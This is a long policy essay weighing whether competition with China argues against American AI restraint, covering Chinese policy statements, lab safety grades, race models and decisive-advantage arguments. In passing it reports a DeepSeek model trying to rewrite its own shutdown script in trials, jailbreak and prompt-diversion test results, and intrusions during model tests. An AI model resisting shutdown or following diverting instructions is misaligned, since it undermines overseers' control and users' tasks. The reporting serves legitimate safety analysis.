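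Given these gaps, OpenAI and Anthropic have more to fear from each other than from any Chinese lab, and the rankings suggest the same. But chip controls and cautious investors limit what Chinese labs can afford, and the figures show much more about those limits than about what the labs want.

### What Beijing says it wants

China's most comprehensive national plan for AI, the AI Plus Initiative, contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence, Transformer reports. Its aims are to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, the government commits only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". China's top economic planners, writing in the *People's Daily*, compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, translates more directly as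 "general-purpose artificial intelligence", so a Chinese official who uses it may be promising less than an English reader assumes.

Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, and that China is competing in several other areas. One is efficiency. Chinese labs design models that activate only some of their parameters for each piece of text, and they store numbers less precisely to save memory. American labs use these methods too, but Chinese labs depend on them more because they have fewer chips. Another area is adoption. Free open-weight models have made Alibaba's Qwen more popular with developers than Meta's Llama. China is also trying to put AI into physical products. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

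An American lab that held back at the frontier would not create an opening for Chinese companies in the robot business. It might lose some customers to Chinese models, but Chan says developers choose those models largely because they are good enough and cost little or nothing, which would be true whether or not the best American model improved.

This evidence, however, compares the Chinese government's plans with American companies' ambitions. The difference between the two governments is smaller. Transformer notes that several of President Trump's advisers also doubted that AGI was near. One of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea "a distraction", and another, David Sacks, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. By Sacks's definition, the two governments do want the same place, but in the market rather than in a race to AGI. American labs began pursuing AGI without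 a government plan, and Chinese labs could do the same.

### Evidence that China wants more

Some Chinese labs say openly that they want artificial general intelligence (AGI). *The three main doctrines* cites a Bloomberg report that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary objective. The writer Rohit Krishnan reports in Strange Loop Canon that Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said he believes in superintelligence. Krishnan thinks a country that cared only about applications would be unlikely to have such people running its top labs.

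Work on robots can also be work on general AI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that enlarging language models will produce general AI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that a truly general AI must be able to act in the physical world. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes local projects based on the similar idea that exposing AI to real-world problems is a step towards general AI. So some of the work Chan counts as a separate race may also be aimed at general AI. If Zhu is right, American restraint on language models would matter less, because the Chinese researchers who follow his approach depend less on them.

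The state is also spending heavily. Chan described a $138 billion national venture capital fund, with robotics among its main targets, and a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to make China nearly self-sufficient in chips. In the new Five-Year Plan, the government calls for "extraordinary measures" to get past American export controls. A country would want its own chips for cars, phones and weapons regardless of superintelligence, so this spending doesn't show that China plans to build it, though Beijing would need those chips if it ever adopted such a plan.

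There is no sign that the state is pooling its computing power. In April 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Skeptic had the stronger case on government policy, since there was no central AGI project and no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. Transformer's article, written after the 2026 plan came out, still found no concerted move to centralise compute. According to DigiChina's *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan*, the government uses the plan to reassert control over where data centres are built, but mainly to stop local officials wasting money on bad ones. The government could use the same authority to assemble a national project if it changed its mind.

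Krishnan thinks China might compete for the same place at the AI frontier. He calls Beijing's disbelief in AGI "an unstable parameter". He points out that the party has a record of moving capital quickly, and that Chinese officials don't always say what they are concentrating on. They would probably also hear of an American breakthrough, because no lab could keep it secret for years.

This is a strong objection to treating the AI Plus Initiative as a forecast, but it is weaker as a forecast of its own, because Beijing can change its goals much faster than it can catch up. If the Chinese government decided to pursue superintelligence tomorrow, it would have to start with the chips it has. China set out in 2014 to lead every major part of the chip industry by 2030, yet in April 2026 Chan still expected its AI chips to trail Nvidia's for the foreseeable future.

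### How Beijing might respond to American restraint

Chinese labs would learn less from a slower American frontier, whatever their government wanted. Beijing could also respond deliberately. It might press its advantage, relax because the threat had shrunk, or take American restraint as proof that the technology is dangerous. A simple rule helps to separate these. Beijing gains from an extra push towards the frontier if

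p × V > C

Here p is how much the push raises China's chance of being first. V is the value Beijing puts on being first, including avoiding an American lead. C is the total downside of the push, including any danger from the AI itself. The numbers below are invented.

| Situation | p | V | p × V | C | Does Beijing push? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before America slows down | 10% | 100 | 10 | 12 | No |
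| America slows, and Beijing sees an opening | 20% | 100 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| Beijing also feels less threatened | 20% | 50 | 10 | 12 | No |
| Beijing still feels threatened but sees more danger in AI | 20% | 100 | 20 | 25 | No |
| Beijing never cared much about being first | 20% | 30 | 6 | 12 | No |

Beijing would press its advantage only if it wanted first place in general AI enough to commit the necessary resources, and believed that the American slowdown was real and would last. Chan's testimony suggests the case in the last row, where Beijing would not pursue first place even if it became easier to reach, because it still wouldn't consider it worth the resources.

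China would relax in response to an American slowdown only if fear of America drives part of the Chinese effort and the slowdown makes America look less frightening. A slowdown that American companies present as a way to stay safely ahead of China would not make America look less frightening.

The third reaction requires Beijing to believe what American labs say about the danger. It could also backfire if Chinese leaders concluded that AI was dangerous because it was powerful, and so wanted it more. If V rises to 150 in the fourth row, p × V is 30, which is again more than C.

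### What China said between July and December

In late July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to help pace the industry. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, found no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. On July 17, Xi Jinping launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, with 29 founding countries, none of them a major Western democracy. He had also urged countries to seize the "historic opportunity" of open-source AI. Both actions came before the employees' petition, so they show the course China was already on, not its response to the petition.

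China's first official reply to an American call for restraint came on September 14, after Amodei's essay. The foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, as worded in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). The Chinese original is a little milder and refers to spreading "threat narratives". The reply is hard to interpret because Amodei had asked for two things at once. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that Amodei wanted companies to slow down, but also wanted Washington to deny China powerful chips and stop it from renting them remotely.

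Guo's second answer, a day later, drew less attention abroad but dealt more directly with safety. Sina's *事关AI风险，中方再回应* (2026) gives the full text. The faster AI advances, Guo said, the more promptly governments must improve their measures against loss of control. He said that China takes AI's risks very seriously, and that a few countries or companies could hardly find a workable solution alone. He neither accepted nor rejected a slower pace, but he mentioned a new version of China's AI safety framework, which the authorities had published the day before.

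ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the head of the Ministry of State Security had also recently called for building up safeguards against AI risks faster. These statements fit the third reaction, but they are weak evidence that American restraint caused it, because China had already signed an international declaration on AI safety in 2023, and officials could hardly have written a safety framework in the two days after Amodei's essay.

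The state-run press, by contrast, argued that the restraint was not genuine. The Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook". In the same newspaper, Qi's *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (2026) cited Chinese experts' view that Americans for and against a slowdown both aim to contain China. Two days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) noted that the companies calling for restraint were still adding computing power, launching models and preparing to sell shares.

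State newspapers write partly for effect, but their suspicion is reasonable. It matters for all three reactions, because a government that thinks a slowdown is a trick sees no opening to exploit, no reason to feel safer and no new evidence of danger. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on safety would look like with a country that is restricting China's access to compute.

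By December, Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed its own work "at a real competitive cost". At a forum in Hong Kong on December 2, senior Chinese advisers responded to American calls for a slowdown, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026), which drew on reporting by the *South China Morning Post*. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, with strict safety rules like those in civil aviation.

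Gao would, however, restrict systems that can exceed their design or change their own objectives, which are close to the systems that worry Amodei. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the discussion, was more cautious than either of them. He warned that the leading companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set.

None of these officials or advisers called for a special effort to overtake the Americans during their slowdown, and none proposed that China slow down too. Most wanted China to carry on, with more attention to safety. That supports Amodei's prediction that authoritarian countries would "simply keep going", but not the stronger idea that they would hurry to fill a gap. This is weak evidence, however, because the American slowdown had delayed work by only weeks, and the Chinese government had little to gain by announcing such an effort.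 The people who run DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba will also have more influence on the pace of Chinese models than the speakers in Hong Kong.

Whether Beijing keeps letting its labs give away their best models is one sign of how it sees AI. It would have less reason to restrict them if it saw AI mainly as a tool for growth than if it had begun to see it as a source of decisive power. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says lab leaders told visitors in July that nobody was pressing them to stop, although press reports said the government was considering export limits on advanced models.

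### Whether talk of a race causes one

*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) explains how American talk might itself change Beijing's mind. To win money and avoid regulation, American companies tell their government that whoever leads in AI will dominate permanently. Chinese leaders hear this too. If they believe it, they will think that falling behind means permanent subjection, so they must catch up or stop everyone else, for example by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. Americans then take China's new urgency as proof that they were right. In the rule above, the talk raises V enough to make a push worthwhile when it wasn't before.

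Some evidence supports parts of this loop. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety measures. Chan also told Congress that American export controls in the first Trump administration and in 2022 and 2023 shocked the Chinese leadership into making chips a much higher priority. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which each side's controls provoke the other's.

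But Chan's example concerns what the United States did, and Beijing would probably have reacted to losing its chip supply whatever Americans had said about superintelligence. Talk of a race helped to justify the controls, so it may have contributed indirectly to that reaction.

The usual reply is that the US and China would be rivals even without the talk about AGI. China's chip plan dates from 2014 and its goal of world leadership in AI from 2017, before most of the American lobbying that Ó hÉigeartaigh's group describes. The $47.5 billion chip fund that Werner mentions was the third such fund in ten years. Each government also wants to be sure that the other can't cut off its access to technology, and would want this even if nobody had mentioned AGI.

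The reply is right about chips, trade and military power. It does less to show that a race to superintelligence would exist anyway, since neither the 2014 plan nor the current ones have superintelligence as their goal. Talk of such a race could turn an ordinary industrial rivalry, which leaves room for several winners, into a contest that each side thinks it must win. Rendall and colleagues give the same warning.

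Krishnan's point about breakthroughs complicates this, because Chinese officials can also learn from what American labs build. They learn more about the value of the frontier from a model that finds thousands of security flaws than from a speech in Washington. If American companies all stopped talking about China but kept releasing such models, Chinese leaders might reach the same conclusion a little later.

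A safety lab that defends its work by pointing to China influences Beijing by building models that show what the frontier is worth and by telling the world that the leading country may dominate the rest. If Beijing does come to want the place at the frontier that Anthropic says China wants, Anthropic will have helped persuade it. Nobody has measured how much one lab's words matter among so many, but China's foreign ministry was answering questions about Amodei's essay within two days.

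## Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

Suppose Beijing did want the lead and a Chinese lab took it. According to premise 4, the world would be worse off than if an American lab led. How much worse depends on the danger. People could lose control of an AI, which would then pursue aims nobody gave it. Individuals could use an obedient AI for crimes such as hacking or making a biological weapon. Or a government could use obedient AI to oppress its own people and dominate other countries.

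### Loss of control

An AI that escaped from a lab in Hangzhou would threaten Americans as much as one that escaped from a lab in San Francisco. For this risk, a developer's nationality matters only if labs in one country are more careful than labs in the other.

Even then, which lab builds the AI first may matter little. Suppose that building a very capable AI carries a 10 percent risk of catastrophe at the best American lab and a 20 percent risk at the best Chinese lab, and that the two risks are independent. If both labs build it, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent, whichever goes first. Going first helps only if the leader can then make the follower safer or stop it. If the American lab went first and halved the Chinese lab's risk by publishing its safety methods, the total would fall to 19 percent.

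If the American lab never built the AI, the total would be 20 percent, which is lower than 28 percent even though the Chinese lab is the more dangerous one. To make up for the risk it adds, the American lab would have to cut the Chinese lab's risk to about 11 percent. These numbers are invented, and an American lab with a risk of 1 percent would have much less to make up for. But even if the Chinese lab is careless, the argument also requires the American lab to be very safe or to have a strong influence on what the Chinese lab does.

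Outsiders can check some of Amodei's claim, which Bauschard disputes, that American companies are "carefully preventing" the risks that Chinese projects would run.

### How careful the labs are

The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3. Scores run from 0 to 4.3. The last column covers the companies' plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

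| Company | Country | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
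| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74, so premise 4 has some support. But the gap between Anthropic and xAI is about twice as large as the gap between the national averages. Judging by this index, replacing Anthropic with xAI would mean slightly less care than replacing it with Z.ai.

The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a lab with strict but secret procedures would score badly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer its survey. Failing to respond probably doesn't fully explain the grades, though, because Z.ai did answer and scored almost the same as Alibaba.

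Chinese labs publish less about their safety testing. Anthropic reports that in 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (October 2026) describes a larger count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results available by launch. Many of the 857 were probably too weak to be dangerous, and the companies may have tested others privately. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes one scheme, run by a state research institute, that Chinese companies can register for. Private tests may make a model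 safer, but they give foreigners little reason to trust it.

In the best-known test, CAISI reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American reference models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. The Commerce Secretary presented the evaluation as "American vs. adversary AI", which is a reason for caution, but political framing can hardly explain so wide a gap. The more important limits are that the model is now old and that the 94 percent figure measures misuse, which is possible even with a perfectly obedient model.

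Concordia AI, a Chinese safety research organisation, ran the same tests on models from 15 developers in late 2025, and the results show a less clear divide between countries. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 for safeguards; Google's models, which were also tested, did not. Only four of the models tested, from any country, scored above 80 on honesty, which Concordia treats as an early warning of loss of control. In May 2026 Concordia reported in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated.

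The most serious publicly known incidents of 2026, such as the break-in at Hugging Face and the three intrusions during tests of Anthropic's models, happened at American labs. The nearest Chinese equivalent is a test result. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of Concordia's trials, or 12 percent when the provider's safeguards were on. American labs have stronger agents and may disclose more, so the shorter Chinese list isn't evidence that Chinese labs are more careful. But the American incidents do make "carefully preventing" too generous a description of American labs.

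The two countries' labs have also moved in opposite directions on their promises. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause alone if their models approached set danger limits. DeepSeek had no published safety framework when the experts graded it, but released one on December 3. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) lists the framework's four main risks as loss of control, cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, and harmful manipulation.

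Liu (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策* that DeepSeek's policy assigns each new model to a tier by comparing it with models already available. Models weaker than the best open-weight model are in the lowest tier, and DeepSeek may publish them after ordinary safety tests. A model that matches or beats the best open-weight one needs further analysis and approval from an ethics committee. If a model matches the closed frontier, DeepSeek needs evidence that it is comfortably below the company's danger limits before releasing its weights. Like Anthropic, DeepSeek reasons counterfactually that a release adds little danger if others have already released something as strong. A model could therefore drop to a lower tier without becoming any safer, because a competitor had published a better one. Liu notes that nobody yet knows whether DeepSeek will keep to the policy when doing so costs money.

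Beijing has also become more explicit about the risk of losing control of AI. In September the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework lists preventing loss of control among its principles and calls for vigilance about AI that improves itself faster than people can predict or control. The committee still puts innovation first. Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The China Media Project warns foreigners not to be "mesmerized" by Chinese rules and promises, and wants them to look at unresolved safety failures.

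Some people who worry about AI think the Communist Party might be better than Washington at stopping a dangerous system, because a party so determined to stay in power would see an uncontrollable AI as a rival, and it can order companies to stop. This is a good reason to think Beijing would want to act, but a weaker reason to think it would find out in time. Officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news from their superiors, and an engineer who warned the public could expect punishment.

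### Misuse by individuals

For misuse, how a lab releases its models matters more than its nationality. Chinese labs have published the weights of many of their best models, so users can remove the safeguards. In July, testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did little even before anyone removed them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 attempted the offensive hacking the testers asked for, and in one of ten attempts it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, so the results don't show whether those safeguards would have held.

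One of the better reasons to think a Chinese lead would be worse is that defenders have some time to prepare while Chinese labs are behind. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners first, and the makers of Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. They did this before any open-weight model was as good at finding the same flaws. If a Chinese lab led and published its best model immediately, attackers and defenders would get it on the same day.

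Whether a Chinese lead would be worse depends on whether the leading Chinese company would keep releasing its models openly. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* concludes that officials did not consider the open release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. But these models trailed the American frontier, and a company that is behind has more to gain from giving its work away. There are signs of more caution with stronger models. Concordia's newsletter reported a staged release for GLM-5.3 in September. In October, it reported new limits on hacking in Kimi and new Chinese export controls on AI, though it did not expect the controls to end open-weight releases. Under DeepSeek's policy, a world-leading model would also face the strictest review.

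### Repression and military power

Anthropic's main argument against Chinese leadership is that AI could strengthen state repression. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and punishment, which limits how far they can go, and Anthropic fears that AI will do this work instead. It points to Xinjiang, where security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Better AI would make such a system cheaper and more pervasive, and Anthropic says Chinese exports of the technology already help other autocrats stifle dissent.

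The danger is real, but much of it doesn't depend on who is first. A model seven months behind the frontier is good enough for a state that wants to read its citizens' messages, so an American lead would delay such abuses by about the length of the lag. In Anthropic's own bad scenario for 2028, Chinese models are still "only a few months behind" American ones, and the harm comes from rapid adoption by the Chinese state, hacking, and cheap exports.

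Being first matters more for hacking and war. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos before an American lab did, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break into American infrastructure through flaws that defenders didn't yet know about. It adds that the Chinese military already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that a government could field a new military capability "in weeks, not years".

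Critics object that repression at home does not show that a government threatens other countries. They argue that foreigners deciding whether to fear a state should ask whether it is aggressive. Many discussions do go straight from "authoritarian" to "dangerous to us" without supporting that step, but Anthropic offers some evidence for it, including Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies. The people a government represses also matter, whether or not it ever attacks anyone else.

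The same test applies to the United States. An American lead keeps the most capable AI away from the Communist Party, but the American military can still use it in war. According to the Future of Life Institute, AI-assisted targeting featured prominently in the American military campaign against Iran. Asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, Amodei said he did not know how Anthropic's system had been used. He maintained that the use broke none of the company's rules because a human had made the final decision.

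### Whether a short lead can be decisive

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination". Mateusz noted that people who want America to race to build AI mostly take for granted that the first country to make it powerful enough would gain such an advantage.

The national argument needs some version of the decisive-advantage claim, because American labs have far more compute and would probably retake a lost lead. The harm from a Chinese lead can be written as

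h × L + q × D

Here h is the harm for each month that China leads, L is the number of months, q is the chance that the lead becomes permanent, and D is the harm of permanent domination. Suppose h is 1, L is 3 and D is 1,000. If q is zero, the total harm is 3, which would hardly justify building something that might kill everyone. If q is 1 percent, the total is 13, and 10 of that comes from the chance of permanent domination. A defender therefore has to show only that the probability of a decisive advantage isn't negligible, not that such an advantage is likely. But an American leader could also make its power permanent, so the comparison needs a q and a D for America too.

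A short lead could become permanent if AI improved itself so fast that a few months turned into a huge gap in ability, or if the leader used the time to sabotage its rival. Anthropic expects advanced AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, which would widen the gap further. But it also rejects the idea that the race has a "finish line" after which one side has won. If the competition never ends, a country that falls behind for three months can recover.

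Mateusz doubts that even a very large advantage would be enough. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments it wanted. Those wars are imperfect precedents, because a state with overwhelming AI might disable its rival's weapons without occupying territory. But China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and unless AI could neutralise nearly all of them, the weaker side could still inflict enormous damage.

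Bauschard asks how a better model would lead to military domination. AI-driven drones need minerals, factories, energy, trained engineers and supply lines, and a high benchmark score provides none of these. He wants to know whether an advantage works outside tests, defeats the other side's defences, and lasts beyond the next release. These are the right questions, but the emphasis on factories doesn't clearly favour his side. China is very strong in manufacturing, so a small Chinese lead in models could be more dangerous than a small American one. By the same reasoning, an American lead would protect the democracies less than Amodei hopes.

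Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that Chinese AI will obey the Party. Amodei's wording avoids this contradiction, since he says China could dominate "even if" its projects escape the risks of losing control. The criticism works better against the hope of an American victory, because a country can't dominate anyone with an AI it doesn't control, and winning the race faster doesn't help it control the AI.

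A large American lead could also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort while it still could.

### Slow diffusion and the two scenarios

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic's paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He mainly objects that countries take a long time to make use of general-purpose technologies. Electricity took decades to transform armed forces, and mattered mostly for communications, transport and logistics. Even at OpenAI, in an experiment where AI wrote all the code for a product, three engineers for a time spent every Friday cleaning up poor output. Ding also thinks China is worse than America at spreading new technology. Chinese businesses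 use cloud computing at half the American rate.

If this is right, a Chinese lead of a few months would end before the army or the economy had put it to use. One of Ding's readers objected that he hardly considers AI that improves itself very quickly. The events of 2026 have strengthened that objection since he wrote in May, because AI has begun to speed up its own development. But faster research doesn't remove the need to build drones and retrain soldiers. Ding is most convincing about weapons and factories. He is least convincing about hacking, where a government can use a new model almost as soon as it has one. He concedes that Chinese rules might require labs to share newly found software flaws with the state, but he finds the rules ambiguous and doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

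He also rejects the idea that the only alternative to a commanding American lead is a world controlled by authoritarian AI. He thinks China could keep pace without spreading its form of government, and that Anthropic is repeating, in reverse, the mistake of Americans who expected the internet to make other countries democratic. Products already mix the two countries' technology. The American company Perplexity has offered the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot, and earlier offered a version of DeepSeek's R1, also Chinese, that was retrained to remove its censorship.

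Test results partly support him. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. But its earlier evaluation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. Chinese models can spread the Party's views abroad, but this depends on the model, the language and what foreign companies change before using the model.

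### How bad a Chinese-led future would be

Writers on the very long-term future disagree about how bad it would be if a Chinese government gained lasting control over AI far more capable than people, and the AI obeyed.

Some people who prefer an American lead still think ordinary people might live well under Chinese rule. AI could make them rich and help planners avoid disasters like the Great Leap Forward, and rulers who no longer feared revolt might allow more free speech. These writers mainly fear a loss of moral progress. Concern for women, minorities and animals has grown partly because people could argue against the beliefs of their time, and a small group with permanent power could entrench its own beliefs. Taiwan shares much of China's cultural heritage and became a democracy, so they object to one-party rule rather than to Chinese culture. The hope for more tolerance is the weakest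 part of this view, because secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control.

Others see much less difference between a Chinese lead and an American one. They argue that an AI that could entrench the Chinese Communist Party could equally entrench whoever held power in Washington, and that a country as unequal as the United States might not share the wealth AI created. Many people outside the two countries don't trust either of them.

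Elections, courts and a free press make permanent rule harder to establish in America, which is a strong reason to prefer an American lead. But these protections depend on people who can refuse orders, and AI could replace some of those people even in a democracy. For now, American companies can still refuse their government, as Anthropic did when it rejected the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. A Chinese lab would find this much harder. However, the Pentagon can still turn to other American developers, several of which are seeking its business.

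## How much restraint the argument rules out

Even if a Chinese lead would be worse, America only has to stay ahead to prevent one, which doesn't require developing AI at full speed. With a lead of around seven months, American labs could lose several months to safety work and still be in front. How much restraint the argument rules out therefore depends on how long the lead is and how much of it the restraint would use up.

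### A lead as a buffer

In his ChinaTalk interview in early 2025, Amodei said a common objection to American safety laws was "absolutely correct": if America slows itself down, China will "just jump ahead". His answer was that America should have a longer lead. If it were two years ahead, he said, it could perhaps spend six months making its AI safe and still be in front. If the two countries were level, Americans would have to worry both that Chinese AI was unsafe and that China would use it to dominate them.

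A country can lengthen its lead by speeding up or by holding its rival back. Amodei expected that America would need to speed up somewhat, but pointed out that doing so leaves less time to be careful. He preferred export controls because they lengthen the lead without making American labs hurry. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

Anthropic argues in *2028* that if Chinese labs are level with American ones or close behind, companies in both countries will feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also expects safety talks with China to go best when America has a large lead.

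A lead over China gives labs room to be cautious but doesn't ensure that they will be. American labs were months ahead of Chinese ones, yet the Future of Life Institute found that four of them had weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally. These companies were also competing with one another, and a lead over China doesn't reduce that pressure.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how a lead affects caution. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

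A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Teams don't care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety depends on its gap over the second team, Δ:

s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1

This is because the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which leaves it with a chance of just under s − Δ of an outcome worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a chance s of an outcome worth 1 − e. It therefore prefers to let the leader win as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which is true when s is no more than Δ/e.

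With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, so the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the gap raises safety to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent. In this model, Anthropic is right that a larger lead allows more caution. Halving the enmity instead would have the same effect.

The follower's enmity is what matters in this calculation. The more China dreads an American victory, the fewer precautions an American leader can take. If chip controls doubled the gap but also doubled that dread, the leader would take no more care than before.

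In a footnote to his ChinAI essay replying to Anthropic, Jeffrey Ding wrote that he was not convinced a large American lead would necessarily be safer, and quoted a passage from the paper about what happens when more teams join the race. In that passage, each team knows only its own capability, and extra teams make a disaster more likely when capability matters little. They make it less likely when capability matters a lot, because only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. The passage concerns the number of teams, not the size of the lead, so it doesn't support Ding's doubt. He argues more convincingly in the same footnote that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation with China on safety, which in the model would be a rise in enmity.

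The table gives the chance of disaster from the paper's formulas when μ is 1. At that value, total safety sets a team back by the full gap between the best and worst possible teams.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
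| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The race is safest in every row when teams don't know how their capabilities compare, but labs can't return to that ignorance when their models appear in public rankings. They could more easily reduce the number of teams, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging groups to merge.

Δ is the leader's gap over the next team, whatever country that team is in. Suppose total safety would set a lab back ten months, and enmity is 1. A lab one month ahead of its nearest American rival and seven months ahead of the best Chinese lab would choose a safety level of 0.1. If all the American labs acted as one team, they could choose 0.7. So American labs can use their lead over China for safety only if they slow down together. A lab that tries to do so alone falls behind another American lab first.

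Amodei recognised part of this in 2025, when he told ChinaTalk that one law can bind OpenAI, Meta, Google and xAI as well as Anthropic, but that nothing comparable binds both the United States and China.

The model ends when one team wins. In reality the follower would finish some months later, and the leader's precautions would not make the follower's AI safer. The model also assumes that precautions only slow a team down, while Amodei wants to use the time for research that could make later AI models safer.

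### How long the buffer would have to be

In September 2026 Amodei wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. America's present lead is shorter than that. If American labs reached those capabilities a year late and Chinese labs kept to their original dates, China would get there five months before America. To stay ahead, America would have to delay China by more than five months, or by more than 17 months if its own delay was two years.

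In his 2025 example, Amodei also proposed using only a quarter of the lead for a delay. At that rate, a seven-month lead would allow a delay of seven or eight weeks, and a one-year delay would require a four-year lead. Even the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would allow a delay of only three to six months.

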